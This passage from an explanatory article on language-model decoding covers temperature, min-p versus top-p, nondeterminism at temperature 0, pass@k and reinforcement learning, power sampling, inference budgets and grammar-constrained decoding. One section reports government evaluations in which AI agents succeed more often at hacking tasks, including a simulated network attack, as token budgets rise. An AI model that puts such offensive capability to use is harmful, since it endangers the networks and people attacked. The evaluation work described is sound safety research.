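At least part of the gain probably came from more answers finishing. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, scored 16–17% at both temperatures, and almost all its answers looped or ran out of tokens. Some randomness can help a model that is close to looping, but not one that compression has already damaged this badly. Two-bit compression is also much more severe than the compression used on most deployed models, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

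Pipis and colleagues studied how loops arise by training a small model to imitate a teacher on a toy search task, which required exploring the branches from a starting point. The small model's errors were correlated over time, so when it returned to the starting point, it tended to rank the same branch first, and greedy decoding took that branch again. On average it looped about 12 times and solved 44% of the cases. When the researchers changed the training data so that visited branches ranked slightly lower, the greedy loops stopped and accuracy rose to 100%.

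Sampling breaks such a loop because it eventually takes a different branch, but it doesn't correct the mistaken ranking. In a harder version of the task, the model's answers at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as the teacher's. A higher temperature is therefore a stopgap, and it makes mistakes more likely when the most likely token is the right one.

A second explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model sample many attempts at a problem, often at a temperature near 1, and then makes the successful ones more likely. This training improves how the weights perform with that sampler. At a much lower temperature, the model produces text that was rare during training, perhaps with fewer of the points where it would have been undecided and stopped to check a step. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above isolates it, which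 would require training otherwise identical models at different temperatures.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 for a similar reason: the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". The guide says, without giving figures, that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. It advises developers who set a low temperature to get repeatable output from earlier models to remove the setting.

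The measurements on other models support the advice only in part. The compressed Qwen3-32B looped more at temperature 0 than at 0.6, but that comparison doesn't show whether 1.0 is better than 0.6. The model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well at 0 and 0.6. Google's own Gemma 4 models performed about the same at temperatures from 0 to 1, though on engineering tasks rather than long competition problems. These results don't refute a warning about a specific larger model, which a developer with a test set could check in an afternoon. Evaluators can no longer treat temperature 0 as a neutral default, since it may understate how well a reasoning model performs at its recommended setting.

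Raising the temperature moderately above 1 seems to do little harm if truncation is strict. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested six models on recent problems from AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition. With top-nσ, accuracy was 40.2% at a temperature of 1.3 and 39.6% at 1. Most of the damage from high temperatures thus appears to come from sampling nonsense tokens rather than from choosing more evenly among plausible ones.

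### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to keep text both varied and coherent at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They reported that 54 human readers consistently preferred stories written with min-p to stories written with top-p. They also reported higher scores with min-p on GSM8K and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of GSM8K problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p.

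Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The readers had also scored stories produced with no truncation, but the original paper left out these scores, which made up a third of the total. Its claim that min-p was consistently better rested on one test that pooled every condition, including one where top-p was set to 0.1. That setting allows little besides the most likely token, and readers rated its stories very low for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues left out the low-diversity conditions and ran 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five, and in one after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the written comments, more readers preferred no truncation than preferred min-p.

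They then used about 6,000 GPU-hours to test nine models on GSM8K, each in a raw and an instruction-trained version, with four samplers and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. A sampler with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared each sampler's best result after an equal number of tries. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second sweep gave nearly the same result, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

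Another part of the original evidence used a language model to judge creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p, 52.0% instead of 50.1%, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.1% instead of 50.4%. Each score has a margin of error of almost four points, so neither selection could have supported a conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues also could not confirm a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it.

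Nguyen and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They added the missing scores, replaced the adoption claim with a list of projects that offer min-p, and ran a new study in which readers scored complete stories from 1 to 10. This time the software applied temperature before truncation. The average scores for quality were:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.05 |
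|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2–7.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.0–1.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At a temperature of 2, moving top-p from 0.9 to 0.95 took the stories from good to unreadable, because it let in a flood of nonsense tokens, as in the cup-of-tea example. Min-p broke down less readily. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that its advantage appears mainly where all the scores are worse than at a temperature of 1, so a writer who wants the best stories gains nothing. For min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 2, the revised paper gives a diversity score of 7.8, the highest in the study, which would mean that readers got more variety in exchange for some quality. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.8 from the published data, and at that score there is no gain in variety to make up for the lower quality.

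The benchmark results need similar care. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. Mistral 7B scores 24.6% with min-p at a temperature of 3, and 0.5% with top-p. Min-p kept the output readable enough to contain an answer, but a score no better than guessing is little evidence that it preserved knowledge of science. The revised paper also gives two different Llama models the same three GSM8K scores with min-p at 0.1 and temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks like a copying error.

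Much of the disagreement is about whether to hold temperature constant. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at a fixed temperature because, they say, users commonly choose one and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its own best temperature. Results from November 2026 fit both approaches. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* describes a test in which models had to look up values hidden in novels of up to a million tokens. At a temperature of 1, models retrieved about the same share under every sampling rule. At 1.5 and the full million tokens, they retrieved 73% with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% without truncation. People who are free to set the temperature near 1 can thus ignore the choice between min-p and top-p, but it matters to those who have a reason to go higher, for instance to get more varied attempts.

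### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

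A language model computes each logit from very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into parts. To save time, a server handles many users' requests in batches, and how the processor splits the sums can depend on the size of the batch. According to Joshi and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as a primary reason users see varying output. Each calculation is repeatable if the batch is the same, but a user cannot control who else is sending requests. A change in batch size can therefore change the text when two tokens are nearly tied, as "eggs" and "butter" are.

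Thinking Machines Lab addresses this by rewriting the basic calculations so that they add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Outputs then match bit for bit, but the change slows the model down. Outputs can still differ if a different processor or software version alters the rounding, or if a provider replaces the model without changing its name. OpenAI lets developers set a random seed and returns a code that identifies the system configuration, but it promises only mostly consistent results.

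The variation can be large enough to affect test scores. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and others in which accuracy on the same test shifted by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. The final answers were often more stable than the wording, so a test that compares only extracted answers will look more repeatable than one that compares whole texts. An evaluator who runs a greedy test once and reports no margin of error is assuming that the server would produce the same result again, which it may not.

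### The case against deterministic decoding

In *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026), Joshi and colleagues oppose making identical output the goal. They argue that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that a single fixed answer per prompt conceals both abilities and failures. They would prefer systems to keep the distribution stable, so that success rates and the frequency of each outcome stay the same from day to day even though individual answers differ.

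Their argument is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and a harmless answer is always the most likely. A greedy test finds no dangerous answers, but users who send each prompt once to a sampled system get about ten. Similarly, a model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding may sometimes answer it when sampling. Greedy tests can also overstate risk. If the dangerous answer is a single token with a 51% chance, greedy decoding gives it every time, which almost doubles the apparent risk. "Underestimates" is therefore right only for rare behaviour.

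Joshi and colleagues also report that abilities that emerge abruptly as models grow do not show up under greedy decoding. The simplest case suggests the opposite. If larger models give the correct one-token answer a probability of 10%, then 30%, then 60%, accuracy rises gradually under sampling but jumps from failure to success under greedy decoding once that token becomes the most likely. Longer answers can behave differently, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely final answer. Their finding may therefore hold for the tasks they chose but not for greedy decoding in general. They also find that methods that vote among several lines of reasoning do worse when every line is the same, which follows almost directly from the definition of those methods.

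The larger weakness in Joshi and colleagues' case against determinism is that it mostly concerns the loss of sampling, while the calculations that Thinking Machines Lab proposes remove only accidental rounding differences. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish the two. An evaluator using these calculations can still sample at a temperature of 1, draw a hundred different answers from a hundred recorded seeds, and reproduce any of them later. This would help with the rare failures that worry Joshi and colleagues, because an investigator could regenerate the dangerous answer and study how it came about. Their objection does apply to the common practice of taking one greedy answer per prompt and treating it as the model's behaviour.

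## How many attempts and how much reasoning a model is allowed

Temperature and truncation affect how a model selects its next token. Whoever runs the model also sets an inference budget, which limits how many answers the model writes and how long each may be. With *k* attempts of at most *L* tokens each, the model writes at most *kL* tokens. Ten attempts will seldom include an answer that the model writes once in 500 tries, and a cap of 8,000 tokens rules out any answer that needs 20,000 tokens of working.

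### What a pass@k curve shows

A pass@k curve plots the share of problems that a model solves at least once against the number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured such curves on 120 AIME problems. They compared two base models, which had no training aimed at these problems, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded correct final answers. Each model wrote 512 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 95% and a cap of 8,192 tokens:

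| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

None of the four curves has levelled off by 256 attempts. For a single problem with success rate *s*, pass@k climbs from near 0 to near 1 when *k* is around 1/*s*. A test mixes problems with very different success rates. If those rates are spread evenly across several powers of ten, each doubling of *k* adds about the same number of solved problems, so the curve is a straight line when *k* is plotted on a logarithmic scale. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, quotes work by Brown and others that often found this pattern. In that work, coverage (the share of problems solved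 at least once) grew as the number of samples increased 10,000-fold.

The right-hand end of a curve depends on rare correct answers. If one of a problem's 512 answers is correct, the estimator gives that problem a pass@256 of 50%, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the average over 120 problems. That one answer may also be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts on about 23% of problems.

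### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the table, the RL versions lead by more than eight points on a single attempt, but the base models have caught up by 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models also overtook their RL versions on mathematics, programming and visual tasks, given enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but teaches it no new ones and makes it lose some. Training on a stronger model's outputs did add new solutions.

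To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. On AIME, the count was five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the RL version, too few to settle much. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, an early reply from 2025, proposes a stricter measure based on the reasoning as well as the final answer, and argues that RL does promote correct reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' data give some reason to worry about lucky guesses. In 16 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average and the RL version 8.0, so the base model had more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

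Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what the fall means. They ask how much pass@k gains from a small increase in a problem's success rate:

$$ \frac{d}{ds}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right] = k(1-s)^{k-1} $$

RL commonly samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In one experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

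The total number of problems a model can solve may fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL has no successful reasoning to reinforce when every sample for a problem is wrong, although a model would need to learn something new to solve such problems.

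In some settings, the RL version stays ahead of its starting model even when both are allowed many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL version solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With just eight attempts per problem, the RL version solved 88.2%, which is still more than the starting model solved with 256.

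*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about models that search for information in several steps. With 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. But this difference comes from five questions gained and one lost, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence than the *AuXSpec* result.

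The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Without truncation, the base model could in principle produce any answer, and a model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. "New" in these studies therefore means that training raised a very low success rate enough to detect in a few hundred attempts. By that definition, both sides can be right about different tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that RL mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

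Zhang and colleagues also show that combining the two models can nearly match the RL version's accuracy on one attempt with less loss of coverage. They generated text with the 4-billion-parameter base model, but used the RL version's most probable token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This mixture solved 19.0% of the problems on one attempt, almost as many as the RL version, and 67.5% in 256 attempts, compared with the RL version's 61.4%. It kept more of the base model's variety, but it requires running both models at every token.

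### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RL mainly makes likely solutions likelier, a sampler might do the same without any training. Karan and Du tested this with the elaborate sampler whose results on mathematics problems appeared at the start. It aims to draw complete answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power α, which they set to 4. The earlier example with openings A and B showed that lowering the temperature to 1/α has a different effect. The reason lies in the weight that each method gives to a candidate next token *v*, where *r* runs over all ways of finishing the answer:

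$$ w_{\text{power}}(v) = \sum_r P(v,r)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{temp}}(v) = \Big(\sum_r P(v,r)\Big)^{\alpha} $$

Temperature sampling sums the probabilities of a token's possible continuations and then raises the total to a power, whereas Karan and Du's target, the power distribution, raises each continuation's probability to the power before summing.

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because that would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when only the ratios between probabilities are available:

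1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler accepts or rejects the rewrite at random, with the probability given below.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

If *y* is the current text, *y*′ the rewrite and *q* the probability of proposing one from the other, the chance of accepting the rewrite is

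$$ A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{P(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right\} $$

The roughly ninefold cost in tokens applies to answers of 679 tokens, the average in their mathematics test. The multiple grows in proportion to the length, so with the same block size it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens. These are the single-attempt scores, with an RL version trained on mathematics for comparison:

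| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
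| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling comes within four points of RL on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beats it on programming, which the RL versions were not trained on. Power sampling's 60-point lead over RL on Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for the sampler, because RL training made that model worse at programming. Low temperature alone achieves 60% to 80% of power sampling's improvement in every row, without extra computation.

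Later work has cast doubt on the explanation. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by growing many partial answers in parallel and copying the promising ones. It is 7 to 40 times faster than the earlier method and about as accurate. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that neither method gets close to the power distribution at realistic compute budgets. In a *Power-SMC* run with 64 partial answers, a few soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final 64 had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simple rule that regularly kept the most probable partial answers reproduced most of the benefit. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the power distribution more faithfully, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. The samplers therefore seem to work by searching for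 text that the model already gives a high probability.

High probability may be a poor guide to correctness on harder problems. On AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter base model scored 9.6% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding. The RL-trained version scored 23.1%. Across their AIME tests, power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On easier mathematics problems, it was two to four points more accurate than ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. Karan and Du's result therefore holds for the fairly short problems they tested, but does not show that a better sampler can replace RL in general.

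### Why coverage needs a checker

As the Codex results showed, a user gains much less from many attempts without a verifier, meaning some way of recognising a correct answer. Without one, coverage may not be a usable ability at all. A program that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 99% chance of including the right option in 16 attempts, but it is useless to anyone who cannot tell which attempt was right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

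Without a verifier, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. Averaged over the four AIME years that Zhang and colleagues tested, the 4-billion-parameter models scored:

| Model | One attempt | Most frequent of 16 | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| RL | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

Voting achieves only about a third of the improvement that a perfect verifier would. More samples don't close the gap, because voting converges on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. According to METR, Brown and others found that both voting and selection by a second model trained to score answers stop improving after several hundred samples. Sharpening can make this worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that samples that become too similar may form a stable but incorrect consensus.

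### Caps, forced stops and effort

A token cap ends the text at a fixed length, whether or not the model has reached an answer. If the model isn't told about the cap, its success rate is the probability that its answer is correct and fits within the cap. Raising the cap then can't lower that rate, and it helps most on problems that need long reasoning. The same cap can affect two models differently. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the RL version's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so the 8,192-token cap probably cut off more of the RL version's work.

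Operators can also make a reasoning model stop early and still get an answer. They insert the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model then answers from what it has worked out so far. To make it continue, they block that marker and add a word such as "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work.

Making a model check its work more often can lower its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's text at places chosen by a fixed rule, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL version used the word 5.7 times per response on its own. The insertions interrupted reasoning that may have been going well. They were made in the middle of a base model's solutions, so the result doesn't show that extending a trained reasoning model's reasoning at the end would do the same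 harm.

An effort setting influences how much a model reasons but, unlike a cap, doesn't set a token limit. The same setting can therefore produce different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the model tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 at the same effort level, and advises developers to leave room for this in the overall token limit. If the two are compared at "high" effort with a tight cap, the newer model may reason more but have less room for its answer.

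### How scores rise with the budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of much larger budgets for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment used six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models worked as agents: they could take many steps, use tools on some tests and submit an answer repeatedly. In half the runs they learned whether each submission was correct. A run counted as solved if any submission was right. The gains beyond the usual published budgets were:

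| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

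On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. Results on FrontierMath were mixed, with the two oldest models levelling off earlier than most of the newer ones. However, the FrontierMath results come from 12 problems, and the average gain has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

The gains on software tasks were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Any claim about whether more tokens help therefore needs to include both the starting and final budgets.

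Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether they were right, and 9.3 when they were not. Even the smaller gain depends on a checker to pick out the correct submission afterwards. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, the scores without feedback fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

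Evidence from hacking tasks is the most relevant to safety. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did level off on this task, after completing most of the steps.

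Token budgets also change estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI measures this as the length, in human working time, of hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to another AISI post, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

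Longer tasks take more tokens, so rising token use does not by itself show that models depend on larger budgets. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more on the same task, relative to what a human would cost. Across 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run rose with the time a person would need for the task, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

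Evaluators often build curves like these by running an agent once with a large budget and reading off its score at each earlier point. METR points out that an agent that knows it has a small budget may plan differently and do better than the early part of a long run suggests. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from long runs, so those curves may overstate how much a larger budget helps. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored. It also describes a common way to choose a single budget, which is to raise the limit until the score stops improving much. This method, which METR has used to measure how long a task models can complete, works only if the curve has a plateau.

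The same total budget can pay for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each, counting any success:

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

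Multiple short runs help most on questions that need no tools. HealthBench scores barely improve with longer runs but rise 28 points with ten runs, although a patient could not tell which of the ten answers was best. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Some tasks need runs of a minimum length, however many attempts the model gets. Zhai and colleagues give the example of an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director, which it can't search for until it has found the director's name. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt does not help.

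### One model under four budgets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives one model 100 tasks and that a single attempt succeeds at these rates:

| Tasks | Cap of 1 million tokens | Cap of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 short ones | 90% | 90% |
| 30 long ones | 5% | 50% |
| 20 very long ones | 0% | 10% |
| 10 beyond the model | 0% | 0% |

The expected scores are then:

| Attempts | Cap of 1 million tokens | Cap of 10 million |
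|---|---|---|
| One | 37.5% | 53% |
| Ten, counting any success | 52% | 83% |

The weights and temperature are the same in all four cases, yet the score more than doubles from the smallest budget to the largest. Ten short attempts and one long attempt have the same total token limit and score almost the same, but they don't solve the same tasks. The long attempt solves two of the very long tasks on average, and the short attempts solve none. With the lower cap, even a thousand attempts would leave the score at 70%. An evaluator might mistake that plateau for the limit of the model's ability, when it comes from the cap.

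Only someone who can recognise a successful attempt can get the 83%. An attacker can often see whether an exploit worked and may be willing to pay for ten long runs. A user who has to pick one of the ten answers without knowing which are correct gets 53%, and a product that makes one attempt under the lower cap gets 37.5%.

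## Forcing output into a fixed format or vocabulary

Constrained decoding excludes answers that have the wrong form, much as a token cap excludes answers that are too long. Developers use constrained decoding when another program has to read the model's output, since one missing bracket can make a database query or a command unusable. The most common format is JSON, which stores information as text in named fields, such as `{"answer": 28}`. A developer can also ask for JSON in the prompt, but the model may still add a sentence of explanation or leave out a quotation mark.

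### From a grammar to a mask

The operator starts with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. The software then repeats four steps for each token:

1. It uses the grammar and the text so far to find the tokens that could still lead to a complete, acceptable output.
2. It builds a mask, which has a one for each of these tokens and a zero for every other token in the vocabulary.
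3. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask, so that forbidden tokens get a probability of zero.
4. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token *v* ends up with the probability

$$ q(v)=\frac{p(v)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}p(u) $$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grammar accepts only a JSON object with one field, whose value must be "yes" or "no". Without the constraint, the model would begin with "The" 70% of the time, "Sure" 10% and an opening brace 20%. The grammar allows only the brace, so *Z* is 20% and the brace's probability rises to 100%. When the model reaches the answer, it gives "yes" a probability of 45%, "no" 15% and "probably" 40%. The mask removes "probably", which raises "yes" to 75% and "no" to 25%, so "yes" is still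 three times as likely as "no".

The first step is the hardest to program because a grammar and a model divide text differently. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier tools took tens of minutes to prepare a common grammar for a model's vocabulary, and that their method does this about 18 times as fast. Masking also requires access to the model's probabilities, so people who use a closed model over the internet can enforce only the formats that its provider supports.

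### Why masking is short-sighted

The mask depends on whether an acceptable ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the model can begin an answer with token A or token B:

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Chosen under masking | Chosen if only valid outputs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 10% | 92% |

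Both tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the mask allows both, and the sampler picks A 90% of the time. When it does, the mask forces an ending that the model would have written 1% of the time without the mask.

The last column shows what would happen if someone sampled freely and kept only the valid outputs. A valid output that begins with A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one that begins with B has a probability of 0.1. A's share is 0.009 out of 0.109, or 8%. In general, the correct probability of a token is

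$$ Q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,c(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,c(u)} $$

where *c(v)* is the chance that the model, writing freely after *v*, produces a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect rounds it up to 1 whenever it is above zero.

The researchers demonstrated the problem by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in a 1. The model did this about 90% of the time when it wrote freely. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under this grammar, the model chose 0 and 1 roughly equally often as the first digit. Whenever it chose 0, it had to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1. Only 30% of the strings now ended in 1.

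Rejection sampling, which means sampling freely and discarding invalid outputs, avoids this bias. In the example with A and B, it takes about nine attempts on average to get a valid output. With a strict grammar and a long text, it can take far too many attempts to be practical.

### Repairing the bias

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample from the model's own distribution over valid outputs with less waste. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking, with *c* set to 1 for every allowed token. It records how much probability the mask removes at each step. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and lowers the estimates of *c* accordingly. If the invalid 99% after token A all lies in the next token, one sample that begins with A lowers A's estimate from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample begins with A only 8% of the time. In a real text, the invalid endings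 are spread over many branches, and the estimate for a branch remains 1 until a sample includes it. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates reach the true values given unlimited samples.

Neither method was consistently better with 2,000 samples per task from Mistral-7B. Masking produced more correct programs on eight of the string tasks and ASAp on five, while ASAp did better on six of the seven bit-manipulation tasks that either method solved. On a task that combines parts of names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On one that turns names into initials, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. ASAp was still far from the right distribution on the initials task after 2,000 samples, and masking's bias happened to favour the most likely output. Even a perfect correction would help only where the model already gives correct programs a high probability.

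ASAp discovers each kind of error only by making it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that this works when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but is nearly as slow as rejection sampling when there are many. On a full grammar for the database language SQL, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, according to *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). That paper's method trains a small correction model in advance and takes three to four seconds per sample. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, as does Karan and Du's power sampler. Whether any of these repairs improves accuracy much depends on how much masking lowers it.

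### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

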